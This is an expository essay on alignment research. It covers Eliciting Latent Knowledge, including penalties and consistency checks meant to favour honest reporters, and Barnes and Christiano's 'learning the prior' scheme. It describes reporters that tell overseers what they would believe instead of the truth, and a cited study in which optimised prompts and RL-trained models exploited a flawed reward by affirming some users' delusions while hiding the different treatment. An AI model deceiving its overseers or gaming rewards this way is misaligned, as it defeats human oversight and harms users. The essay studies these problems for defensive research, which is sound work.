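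If assistance could teach people everything the predictor knows, no such situations would remain. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it could do so with an acceptable amount of computation. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves its predictions. People and their assistants have to reach the same knowledge by steps that people can follow, and there is no reason to expect this to take the same amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might take far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. With so little extra computation, the predictor may well know things that no debate or tree of subquestions would reveal.

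People could also collect better evidence by having AI assistants design increasingly ingenious sensors, until predicting what people would see became more complicated than translating the truth. In his post on mismatched world-models, Christiano suspects that a model could still find a simple strategy that skips the details of how the assistants work. He expects the intended model to gain only a modest, fixed advantage unless the sensors become impossible to fool. He also finds it strange to need physical sensors to extract information that the model already has.

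A stronger overseer is at least harder to predict. The computing budget for the assistants grows with the predictor, so a model that imitates people using them might also have to become more complex. Whether this is enough to favour the intended model depends on how quickly translation becomes more complex.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, the labels cannot separate them. The designers can then add a *regulariser*, a term in the training loss that penalises some feature of the unwanted reporter. Training would then select the reporter with the smaller penalty.

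Christiano and colleagues test several penalties on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker looks for a coherent situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. A single situation, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal. The counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

A penalty on complexity looks promising if the reporter has to supply its own model of the person, because a reporter that simulates the person then needs their whole world-model to answer even one question. An intended reporter that only answers questions about diamonds needs only the translation of "diamond" and a few related concepts. But the translation may become longer as the predictor grows, while the person's world-model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields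 and someone asks how many people are in a room, the translation has to go from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. With enough such layers, simulating the person becomes the shorter option. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that the physical world has only so many layers, but suggests that other mismatches could have the same effect.

If the predictor already contains a model of the labellers, as in Christiano's trillion-bit example, the penalty favours the wrong reporter from the start.

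Penalising computing time has a better chance. The predictor has already inferred where the diamond is, and the intended reporter can reuse that result, whereas a simulated person has to work everything out from the footage. This advantage might even grow as the predictor does. The breaker answers that the inference might be easy for the questions used in training. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, reading the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person watching an ordinary video. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as decrypting a message, but they give the intended reporter no advantage if the predictor can't make them either. Christiano and his co-authors consider this counterexample weaker than the others. Somebody might still construct a dataset of questions that are hard for a simulated person and easy for the intended reporter.

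A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The intended reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the overseer-predicting reporter can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because what a viewer will believe is unclear before then. Penalising reporters for relying on late stages of the computation would therefore seem to favour the intended reporter.

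The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that nobody will notice, then steals the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has established that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by stopping when it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would answer sooner than the intended reporter, but it would say that the diamond was never stolen even if the robber took it.

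Another proposal is to train with a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. A reporter that translates what a predictor knows is specific to that predictor, much as a dictionary is specific to one language. A reporter that predicts the overseer simulates a person who needs only the footage, so it would work with many predictors. But it could escape the penalty by containing a description of the expected predictor and producing nonsense when attached to any other. That description might be short even for an enormous predictor. For example, a simulation of physics can contain a huge number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

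### Consistency checks across questions

The penalties so far depend on how a reporter computes a single answer. People could also compare its answers across many situations. Suppose two situations involve almost the same actions, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. The intended reporter describes the tampering in both, while a reporter that predicts what people would say describes it only where they would see it. Someone who compares the two answers may notice this difference.

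Once training penalises such patterns, a false answer has to be consistent with the reporter's answers to other questions. There are exponentially many possible comparisons between answers, and the reporter has no information in advance about which ones people will make. Reporting the truth might then take less computation than keeping false answers consistent.

The breaker replies with a reporter that searches for any set of answers that satisfies the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false set always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also use simplicity to choose between consistent theories. The checks depend on what people understand, so the effort needed to pass them may not grow with the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, passing the checks could then take less computation than translating. Christiano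 and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and say that some consistency check may well give the intended reporter a large advantage.

Readers of this work discussed a reporter that uses a world-model of intermediate size. If a person's model has size N, the intermediate one might have size 2N and the predictor's 10^12 × N. The reporter could then run the intermediate model many times, looking for errors that people might catch, and still do less work than the translator. A sceptic replied that the intermediate model would miss many things that the predictor understands, and so would not reliably win. The disagreement is about whether the people checking would catch the errors that the intermediate model misses.

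In the post on mismatched world-models, Christiano considers a similar check based on small changes. If a hacked camera shows a cat that is not there, a slightly different hack should still count as a hack. The intended correspondence c meets this condition, but a model that predicts a person's conclusions would report a real cat when the hack is perfect and a hacked camera when it is slightly flawed. Training could penalise such jumps, but it is hard to define a small change in the AI's own representation of the world. Christiano found no good way to learn this without relying on how a person would interpret the observations, which the check is supposed to avoid.

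The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When two different events produce identical footage, the intended reporter can tell them apart, but a reporter that predicts what people would say must give the same answers for both. However, the overseer-predicting reporter can add variety artificially by working out all the stories a person would consider compatible with the footage and picking one at random, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness. Its answers then vary without describing what happened. Where simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge into answers, so is this strategy.

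### Making the two models share parameters

Christiano's 2021 proposal instead tries to make the intended model simpler by using its translation rules to specify part of the world-model. The network has one world-model and two output heads, one that gives the intended answer and one that predicts what people would say. The first training stage specifies both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest of the world-model, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of reliable training answers.

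With N for the trillion bits of the world-model, the first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits, because it includes both the 10,000 bits of the intended head and the 1,000 bits of the predicting head. Filling in the other half would normally cost another N/2. But most ways of filling it in would produce people who use words wrongly, and the heads would then disagree. If only one possible model of people in 2^10,000 uses language correctly, the condition rules out the rest and saves 10,000 bits. The total is

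(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which is what the overseer-predicting model costs on its own. The overseer-predicting model derives language from its knowledge of people, while this procedure specifies language first and uses it to work out much of what people are like.

This would remove the prior's preference for the wrong model without creating one for the right model. To create one, Christiano suggests labelling data in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex process, people also use recordings, several witnesses and amplification, so they can catch the simple process's mistakes. The heads have to agree on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The head whose answers people will use also has to fit a larger dataset, which includes some cases where the simple process is wrong.

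A head that only predicts the simple process cannot fit the larger dataset. Christiano supposes that predicting the complex process takes 2,000 bits, because the process involves models as large as the one in training, which that model cannot easily simulate. Pairing the intended head with a head that predicts the simple process takes N + 1,000 bits, as before. A pair in which both heads predict the complex process takes N + 2,000, so the pair with the intended head would be favoured by 1,000 bits. The calculation also requires that agreement between the simple and complex processes is not so surprising that it reduces a wrong pair's total by 1,000 bits, and Christiano calls his assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

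Hubinger finds that other models can use the same savings. A network can define its heads so that their agreement enforces almost any condition, using only the bits needed to state that condition. For example, the heads might agree only if the world-model can predict one part of each training input from the rest. This condition would determine most of the world-model, probably including how people use language. Requiring the intended head to agree with people would then save few additional bits, because the condition would already have provided the savings from language. The intended head would still take 10,000 bits to specify, so the prior would again favour the overseer-predicting model.

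Hubinger considers this close to fatal for the original proposal. He tries requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer contains information about the training data. But nobody could correctly answer every possible question, so the revised version has to exempt questions that the people in the world-model would not understand. If those people understand nothing, every question is exempt and the condition holds automatically, a problem Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". Training would not simply choose such people, because they would not fit the training answers. But a condition that such a simple model of people can satisfy no longer rules out enough alternatives to save the 10,000 bits.

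A model could also represent people who never bring about some complicated event, such as living for a million years, and so avoid specifying what they would do if it happened. Hubinger thinks there may be fixes, such as replacing the test of understanding with a class of basic facts that is simple to define without any model of people. He does not expect this to be very difficult.

Christiano found a separate weakness in his proposal when he considered mismatched world-models. In that case, the intended model needs extra bits to specify the correspondence c, whereas the alternative specifies the person's world-model directly. People may have arrived at their world-model by looking for simple ones that predict well, so it would take few bits to specify under a simplicity prior. There is no particular reason for c to be simple too, so c may take more bits than it saves.

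Letting the reporter reuse the predictor's parameters is a more ordinary form of sharing and can help the reporter learn from fewer examples, but Christiano and colleagues warn that it may favour a reporter that imitates people.

### How accurate the labels have to be

All of these remedies assume that the intended model fits the training answers as well as a model that predicts the overseer. If the labels contain systematic errors, enough data would favour the model that predicts those errors, whatever the prior.

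Christiano aims for labels without any errors that the model could identify, but he does not think they have to be perfect. Suppose people count the chairs in a room and miss one hidden behind something. The mistake does harm only if the model has information about the hidden chair and can predict that people will miss it.

People can reduce errors in the training data by comparing pairs of answers and penalising one only when it is clearly worse than the other. They can also leave out cases they are unsure about and train another model to point out how they might be mistaken. Learning from fewer examples also helps. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the intended reporter, Christiano and his co-authors expect training to tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They think the problems with the data are more likely to be solvable than the problem with the prior.

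It is also unclear what counts as the honest answer to an open question. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that many true statements could answer one, and that choosing among them requires knowing what the person asking cares about. A model that always chose well might have to do something very close to predicting a person. Christiano replied that people could use the model for closed questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and hold a debate about which overall answer is best. The commenter thought this moved much of the problem elsewhere without solving it.

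### Whether honesty generalises in practice

The builder and the breaker consider possible cases, and real networks may turn out to be more or less honest. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asked other researchers to test this by training models to answer honestly where people can check, then seeing whether the models stay honest where people can't. He thought that experiments with the systems of the time could already teach a great deal. EleutherAI's project page on the same problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, notes that the most common way to investigate what a deep-learning model knows is some version of asking it. A model that predicts its overseer would pass such a test whenever the researchers shared the overseer's mistakes.

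Honest behaviour in a weak model would be limited evidence that stronger models would be honest. A weak model may not understand its overseers well enough to predict their answers, so trying to predict them would score badly and training would not reinforce it. This strategy scores better as models learn more about people and about their own training. Christiano expects it to fit the data at least as well as honesty by the time models reach human level.

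Some people hope that debate and similar methods will keep weaker systems safe, and that those systems will help find a lasting solution to this problem before anyone relies on much stronger systems. Christiano and colleagues prefer to look for a method that works however capable the model becomes. At the end of 2021, Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

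He still believed that something like amplification would be needed, and a search for an explicit world-model that people can use to make predictions. But in his post on the naive strategy, he had come to think that this world-model would sometimes need neural networks to translate between the model's internal representations and human language. Training those networks to translate honestly would raise many of the same difficulties.

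## Learning the prior: the training procedure step by step

Christiano builds his scheme for finding an explicit world-model from a case that needs no machine learning. Suppose D and D* are both small and ordinary human forecasts are good enough. Then a person can read all of D, learn what they can from it, and forecast the answer to each question in D*.

If D* is large but D is still short enough to read, the person can make forecasts for a random sample of the questions in D*, and a network trained on those forecasts can answer the rest. The network only has to imitate the person on more questions from the same pool, so it is still the person who applies the lessons of D to D*.

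This stops working when D is too large for a person to read. Christiano's solution is to search for a few pages of background material, z, that summarise what can be learned from D, such as explicit methods for forecasting and extending trends, a few important assumptions, and guesses at a wide range of empirical quantities. A person who has not read D can still judge how plausible z is. They can also assume z is true and use it to make forecasts, considering only one data point at a time. In the flood example, z might contain the sentence "floods follow heavy snowfall". Anyone who accepts this will forecast a flood after every snowy winter, and a computer can compare the forecasts with the record. The aim is to find a z that people consider plausible and that leads them to forecast the known outcomes well.

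Christiano points out two large problems. First, to compete with ordinary training, the search for z must be nearly as easy as training a network on D directly, and it looks harder. Second, the forecasts would only match those of a person who had read a few pages about D, and someone who had spent years practising on D would do better. Amplification and debate are meant to help with the second problem. If models help people judge and use z, it can be as large as a library, although a z that nobody can read through creates new difficulties.

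### The algorithm

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a simplified version that leaves out amplification and debate. It trains three models. M_prior estimates the log-probability that people would assign to a text z. M_L estimates the log-probability that they would assign to an answer y to a question x if they took z as true. M_test does the same for questions from D*, using only the final text z*. The procedure is as follows.

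1. People rate how plausible various candidate texts are, and M_prior learns to predict their ratings.
2. People take a candidate z as true and rate how plausible y is as an answer to x, for pairs (x, y) from D. M_L learns to predict these ratings.
3. A search looks for the text z* with the highest value of M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y | x, z), where the sum runs over every pair in D.
4. As the search moves to new texts, people rate those as well, and M_prior and M_L train on the new ratings.
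5. People take z* as true and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. M_test learns from their answers and then answers the remaining questions.

The score in step 3 is the usual sum of a log-prior and log-likelihoods, but here both come from people's judgements. Barnes describes the procedure as more a research proposal than an algorithm, because so many serious questions are open.

Few people could say whether a page of assumptions has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. Barnes therefore suggests asking them which of two texts or two answers is more plausible, and training the models on these comparisons. This is enough for the search, which depends only on how much better one text is than another. If people consider z twice as plausible as a rival, its log prior is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the absolute probabilities are.

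Searching over text is difficult because text changes in discrete steps, so gradient descent can't be applied to it directly. Christiano proposes that people guide the search by suggesting new hypotheses or changes to the current one. A model could learn to imitate their suggestions, and the search would then explore only the kinds of text that this model produces. He adds that M_L needs to be accurate only for texts z close to the current one.

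A reader of Christiano's post suspected that M_L would learn facts about D on its own, since they would improve its predictions, and might then score well with almost any z. Christiano replied that M_L is trained to predict what a person would say about x after accepting z, not to predict D. Training would penalise it for giving the true answer where that person would give a wrong one. A fact about D can therefore improve the score only by appearing in z, where people can see it. Christiano compares the amplified human to the programming language of a universal prior, and z to the program that the search selects, so the language here is whatever people can understand and use.

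Another reader asked how this differs from training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes answered that nothing would force such explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In her scheme, people use z to make the predictions themselves, so z gets a low score if it sounds good but does not help them.

### Which steps are IID

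All three models imitate people, and each is used on the same kind of case it learned from. This holds for M_test because it learns from a random sample of D*. M_prior and M_L need step 4 because the search looks for texts with high scores. If M_prior has learned only from ratings of early candidates, it may greatly overrate a strange text that the search finds later. New ratings from people correct the mistake.

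Christiano warns against training a model on questions from D and then running it on D*. The designers should either use separate models for D and D* or train one model on questions from both. The procedure moves from D to D* only when a person who has accepted z* considers a new question.

In ordinary training, the network makes this step, and nobody can check how well because nobody has the answers to D*. In the scheme, people can say what they would conclude from z* about any question in D*, so the designers can always test whether M_test imitates those people correctly. Barnes expects the final labels to be right as long as the models can learn people's judgements from plenty of random examples. With weaker models, the result would depend on both the people's abilities and the models'.

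This protects against a systematic shift between training and use, but not against failures too rare to show up in the sample. Accurate imitation also doesn't guarantee true answers, because if z* is misleading, M_test will reproduce the mistakes of people who believe it.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. D contains labelled photographs of many breeds, and every husky in it is standing on snow. The photographs in D* have no labels, and some of the huskies there are standing on grass. The labellers know what dogs and breeds are, but they would not recognise a husky. No guidebook exists, so the scheme has to produce one, which is z.

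One possible entry describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another is a rule to label a picture "husky" if its bottom half is mostly white. Both give the right label for every husky in D. A network's inductive bias probably does not favour the description, but people do, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog and not on the ground. The search therefore selects the description. When labellers later see a husky on grass, they use the description to label the picture correctly, and M_test learns to do the same.

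As an invented example, suppose that people consider the description 100 times as plausible as the snow rule before seeing any photographs. This gives the description a lead of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the two entries fit D equally well, the lead stays the same and the description wins.

But labellers might do slightly better with the snow rule, perhaps because some of the dogs are half hidden while the snow is always visible. Suppose that the snow rule gains 0.05 nats per photograph on average, as it would if labellers gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 with the snow rule and 0.856 with the description. After n photographs, the description's lead is

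4.61 − 0.05n

which becomes negative at n = 93. After 1,000 photographs, the snow rule is ahead by about 45 nats, a factor of roughly 5 × 10^19.

A better guidebook could remove this advantage. It might describe the dog and add that the photographers who made this collection photographed all their huskies on snow. Labellers could then use the snow as a clue in D and would know not to rely on it elsewhere. If people thought there was a one in ten chance of such a coincidence, this entry would still be ten times as plausible as the snow rule, and it would fit D equally well. It would therefore beat the snow rule for any number of photographs. However, the search will find this entry only if the people or models who suggest changes to z propose it.

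Barnes does not consider the example realistic. Anyone who wanted to label dogs would use an existing guide, or let the labellers look through D and take notes. The scheme is for cases where the patterns in D are too complicated for that. Even with dogs, written instructions may work much less well than seeing examples, and people who check for listed features may do worse than people who recognise patterns unconsciously. Adding a diagram of each breed's main characteristics might help.

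### The connection with Bayesian updating

One reader asked why people could not state what they believe about the task directly, without giving a prior and likelihoods separately. Barnes replied that they would first have to learn from all of D, which they cannot do. They can judge how plausible z is before seeing the data, and how likely each data point is given z. The computer combines these judgements across the dataset to approximate what people would believe if they had read all of it.

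So far, z has been a single hypothesis. Christiano wants it to represent a full posterior, which can include uncertainty. For example, z might state that each person with a certain disease infects between 2 and 3 others on average, with every value in that range equally likely. In this version, z is a probability distribution q over hypotheses h, and its prior term depends on how far q is from the prior distribution p. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

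KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)]

This penalty is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If people initially considered every value from 1 to 5 equally likely, narrowing the range to between 2 and 3 adds a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The narrower range has to fit the data well enough to offset this penalty.

According to the appendix of Barnes's post, using this term makes the scheme equivalent to a correct Bayesian update on all of D. But the formula printed there adds the divergence inside a maximisation, whereas the standard variational objective subtracts it:

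F(q) = Σ q(h) log P(D | h) − KL(q ‖ p)

By Bayes' theorem, the right-hand side equals log P(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest when q is the posterior, so maximising F gives the correct update.

With a plus sign, the search would score z higher the further it moved from the prior. In the husky example with equal fit, the correct formula keeps the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the description. The printed formula would put all the weight on the snow rule, because that gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for putting all the weight on the description. The plus sign is evidently a mistake, since the same appendix defines M_prior as a log-probability, which is never above zero.

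Even with the sign corrected, the equivalence holds only if the likelihood term averages *log-probabilities* over the hypotheses in z. A person who uses z to forecast one data point will naturally average the probabilities themselves. Suppose z gives half its weight to "this coin always lands heads" and half to "this coin always lands tails". On any single toss, a reader of z gives heads a probability of one half. A record of ten heads and ten tails therefore gets the same score as under a fair coin, although a correct Bayesian update would reject both hypotheses because each rules out that record. Judging each data point separately makes the task manageable for people, but it drops the requirement that one hypothesis explain all the data.

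Accounts also differ on whether z* should count as a full posterior. Barnes told Filan that z* is meant to be the best distribution, not a maximum a posteriori estimate (the single most probable hypothesis). But *notes on learning the prior* finds this ambiguous. Christiano also describes z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on the historical data, and according to the notes, every concrete account of the scheme seems to lead to a single best estimate.

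Relying on the most probable hypothesis can give a different forecast from using the full posterior. Suppose that, given the data, one hypothesis has a probability of 40 per cent and predicts a flood next spring, while two others have 30 per cent each and predict none. The most probable hypothesis predicts a flood, but the full posterior gives a 60 per cent probability of no flood. A single text could describe all three hypotheses and their weights, so searching for one best text does not require choosing one hypothesis. People would then have to weigh the hypotheses correctly each time they used the text.

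### What the scheme adds to amplification and debate

Rules of thumb learned from data are hard to defend in a debate. In an example Barnes gave Filan, two debaters disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One says conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than working out the forces, simply because it has worked better on past problems. The other claims the opposite.

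The debaters could narrow the dispute to a single past problem, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. But to answer every challenge honestly, a debater would need a correct count for each part of the record, and would have to go through the whole record again for each new rule of thumb. Barnes considers this impractical.

The scheme instead goes over D once and records the lessons in z*. A debate can then end in a step of reasoning the judge can check or in a statement from z* about the data. In the physics dispute, the debaters would look up in z* when each approach tends to work. Barnes argues that without z*, debate could answer the same questions only if its tree of arguments included, at arbitrary points, subtrees as large as the entire training set. She considers this a ridiculous amount of computation, so she thinks the scheme lets debate solve more problems, not just solve the same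 ones faster.

One of Christiano's readers proposed running amplification on D* directly and letting people consult D when they needed it. Christiano answered that people would still have to work out what to do with D, and that what they came up with would have to be at least as useful as what a network learns from D. The reader accepted that using z is clearly better if z is much smaller than D, because people condense the data once and reuse the result.

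Another reader asked Barnes whether the scheme improves only capability, since people could already run amplification or debate on D* and browse D, and having z makes neither method more honest. Barnes replied that capability and safety are hard to separate here. When a model knows an answer only because it has learned from a huge dataset, people who have only debate can go through the dataset again, which is very slow, or refuse to rely on the answer. Both options limit what the system can do. The remaining option is to use the answer and hope it is correct, which is a safety problem. On this account, the scheme improves safety by reducing the need to rely on answers people cannot check, without making any particular debate more reliable.

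### Whether people can supply the prior

A reader of Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and that this is a large part of why they need science. If the human prior is unreliable, it seems a poor basis for a safety method.

Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at this, but said that the best prior available is the best one an amplified human can give. Amplified humans could use a neural network's prior if they concluded it was better than their own, so in theory their prior should never be worse than the network's. She also thinks that science is mainly about collecting data and measuring likelihoods. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of data, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

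The husky figures suggest that the prior does not have to be precise. If people overstated the description's advantage by a factor of ten, the snow rule would need only about 46 more photographs to overtake it. When two hypotheses fit equally well, the search chooses the right one as long as people rank them correctly, so a preference of two to one works as well as a hundred to one. A full posterior requires more precision, because odds of two to one would leave a third of the weight on the snow rule.

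Barnes's reply shows that people have no better option by their own standards, but not that their prior is good. If amplified humans wrongly trusted a neural network's prior, its faults would return. For example, Barnes described to Filan a z that just tells the reader to copy the output of a large neural network. This z would fit D extremely well, and people who followed it on D* would again be relying on the network to generalise.

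A low prior may not be enough to exclude the instruction to trust the network. At 0.05 nats per example, the network's advantage over a billion examples would be 50 million nats, far more than any ordinary judgement of implausibility could offset. Barnes hopes that whenever the network contains structure that people could understand, some other z will present this structure openly and score higher than the instruction to trust the network. She thinks this may be achievable, but finds it unclear how z should be represented to make it happen. She also told Filan that nobody yet had a version of the scheme that seemed likely to work in practice.

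### Experiments with hypotheses written as text

The closest thing to a test of the human prior comes from cognitive science. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Kevin Ellis (2023) had a language model propose hypotheses in plain English from a few examples. He then computed a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, with each weight based on a prior and a likelihood.

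In the first task, people see some numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it. The likelihood favours narrow concepts, because a concept with fewer members gives each of them a higher probability. For example, if the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the concept "powers of two from 2 to 64" has six members, while "even numbers up to 100" has fifty. Ignoring a small allowance for errors, the likelihood is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times higher under the first concept.

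Ellis compared two priors. One was the probability that a pretrained language model assigned to the wording of the hypothesis. The other was a small layer of adjustable weights on top of a network that represents the meaning of sentences. Ellis fitted these weights until the system's predictions matched people's judgements. The fitting procedure inferred how plausible participants found a hypothesis from how they classified examples, so they never had to state it. This is an alternative to the ratings in step 1 of Barnes's procedure.

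The second task used data from an earlier experiment, in which 1,596 people tried to learn 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "green triangles". With 100 proposed hypotheses per batch of examples, the fitted system explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's responses and came within 3 per cent of their accuracy. A rival system that searched through about a billion candidate programs matched people slightly less well. Ellis found that fitting the prior was critical in this task, because the pretrained prior was highly sensitive to a hypothesis's wording and could not learn to respond to its meaning.

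Ellis also tested the prior on two new concepts with 16 new participants. The system correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" after two batches of examples. For "shapes with the least common colour", it predicted four batches and people needed three. This is some evidence that a prior fitted to people's judgements carries over to concepts outside the original data. But the hypotheses were short, a language model translated them into Python code to test them, and the examples did not change in the way that D* differs from D. The experiment therefore did not test the case that motivates Christiano's scheme.

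More recent work searches for written instructions, or prompts, that make a language model perform well. *BayesPO* (2026) scores each prompt by its log-prior plus the log-likelihood of the correct outputs, summed over the examples. This score has the same form as the one in step 3, but its prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's words, which favours fluent text. "If there is snow, label the picture husky" is fluent, so this prior would do little to exclude it.

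*BayesPrompt* (2026) describes a way to draw samples from the posterior instead of looking for one best prompt. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to the prompt and accepts it with a probability of

min(1, [π(new) × Q(old | new)] / [π(old) × Q(new | old)])

Here π is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and Q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new prompt from the old one. Over enough steps, the algorithm visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. Since the algorithm uses only ratios, people could in principle supply the prior by comparing texts. The algorithm could also provide the full posterior that Christiano wants, as a collection of texts.

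The method in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) keeps several written hypotheses at once and has a language model suggest improvements to each. Its acceptance rule compares only how well the old and new hypotheses fit a small batch of data, with no term for the prior. If the husky description and the snow rule fitted the batch equally well, the acceptance ratio would be 1, so the method would always accept a change from the first to the second. Any preference for sensible hypotheses would have to come from the language model's suggestions.

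Writing lessons down as text is useful only if people can recognise the bad ones. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tested this with three tasks whose reward functions had deliberate flaws. It used the optimiser from *GEPA*, in which a language model studies the results of many attempts and rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only if those users had previously trusted AI advice uncritically. The resulting prompt included explicit instructions to check the user's history and confirm or reject the belief accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward, learned similar behaviour but rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were treating the two groups differently.

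Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions. The flawed reward generally fell, while performance on the intended goal improved. In Christiano's scheme, people's disapproval would affect the search through the prior, whereas here the model deleted the instructions after the search. The result still supports the assumption that reading a learned text can reveal a bad rule.

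Some of the edited prompts still caused bad behaviour indirectly. One had lost its main description of the exploit but still told the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make it endorse users' delusions. A text can therefore influence its reader in ways its plain meaning does not reveal. Biddulph and colleagues think a careful person could probably notice such leftover instructions in a single prompt. This becomes harder as prompts grow, and *PREFPO*, another paper on prompt optimisation, reports that existing methods can expand prompts to 14.7 times their original length.

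In two of the three experimental tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Biddulph and colleagues see much room for improvement but suggest some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words.

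## Representing a world-model too large for a person to read

Learning the prior is worth using only if its answers are about as good as those of a network trained directly on D, and a few pages of text will rarely be enough for that. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits. At 3,000 characters to a page and 8 bits to a character, they would fill about 670,000 pages, which would take a person about eleven working years to read at two minutes a page. Much of what the weights hold is probably redundant, so this overstates what the network has learned, but a good deal of what it has learned is also hard to express in English.

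Barnes illustrates this with a blind person who has to label the dog photographs from a written z. The text would have to explain how to process each picture pixel by pixel, calculate where the edges are, and work up from there to ears and tails. Sighted people don't need such instructions to recognize dogs, but they have no comparable ability for protein folding. Barnes considers this the biggest problem with text.

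Some datasets can be condensed to a few lines. One of Christiano's readers gave the example of planetary movements, which the laws of physics summarise. Nobody knows whether the lessons in a large forecasting dataset could be condensed as well, so Christiano looked for forms of z that could be very large and still useful to a person.

### A library, and a model that recites it

In his first version, z is a library of books about important facts and rules of thumb, which nobody reads in full. To answer a question x, two models debate what to predict about x, assuming everything in the library is true, and each quotes short passages that support its case. In the flood example, one debater might quote from a chapter on melting snow and the other from a page on how the dam's operators behave in dry years.

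*Notes on learning the prior* compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. According to the essay, using such a z should be easier than judging its plausibility, since a question usually depends on only a small part of z, while z's plausibility depends on all of it. Barnes notes that people would need an aligned model with enough time and capacity to read z and pick out the relevant parts for them.

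Searching for the best text, z, is even harder. Christiano thought that z might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that uses it, so he proposed storing it in another model, M_z, which outputs the i-th word of z when given the number i. A text of a trillion words then never has to exist in full. The search adjusts M_z, and a debater who wants to quote a passage retrieves the words at those positions from M_z.

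Christiano doubted that this would work for plain running text, because M_z's task would be too hard. A position number doesn't indicate what a passage is about, so M_z would have to store the layout of the entire library in its weights.

### Trees that unpack one step at a time

He was more optimistic about making z a tree, in which a complex object refers to slightly simpler ones, and so on down to something a person can read. The idea comes from his earlier work on "approval-maximizing representations", in which he considered how an overseer could train a long-lived AI system to store information in a format the overseer cannot read.

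The simplest case is a compressed image. One network, the encoder, turns the image into a code, and another, the decoder, turns the code back into an image. A person who can't read the code can still compare the restored image with the original, and these comparisons train both networks. The person can also supervise work done on the codes. If a third network is supposed to turn a winter scene into a summer one by changing only the code, the decoder can turn both codes back into images for the person to judge.

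For larger objects, Christiano starts with snippets of English that take five seconds to read. A *message* is a snippet plus a list of other messages it refers to, with up to 1,000 snippets in all. A person helped by copies of an AI agent can work with messages of this size and train an encoder that compresses each one into a single symbol of a denser language. A new agent learns to work in that language. With the new agent's help, the person can handle messages made of up to 1,000 of the new symbols, train a second encoder, and repeat the process.

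Every level multiplies the size by up to 1,000. A symbol two levels up can unpack into a million snippets, which would take 58 days to read without a break, and a symbol three levels up into a billion, which would take 158 years. But a person who wants one detail only has to unpack three times, choosing which part to follow each time. If z has this form, M_z receives an object and produces its parts, so it never has to output a text.

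The weakness of the proposal is that the encoder can't keep everything, and it learns to drop whatever the overseer doesn't expect to need. A detail that seems irrelevant in any one message may matter when it recurs across thousands of them, but by then the encoder has discarded it. Christiano wrote that it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic, and he took it only as a sign that there was no philosophical obstacle to training a system on representations that people cannot read.

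### A compact code for a whole tree

M_L, the model that predicts how people would answer if they accepted z, has to receive z in some form. It can't take in the whole of M_z for every question. Christiano's solution is to give M_z a second input, a short code k. Each k makes M_z unpack a different tree, so a single trained model stands for a distribution over possible world-models. M_z learns this distribution by imitating the world-models that amplified humans propose. The other models receive k as well, and the search looks for the code that maximises

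log P(k) + Σ log P(y | x, k)

where P(k) is the plausibility that amplified humans assign to the tree behind k. The search now moves through a small space of codes instead of an enormous space of texts. The winning code, k*, means nothing to a reader, and people learn what it stands for by putting questions to M_z.

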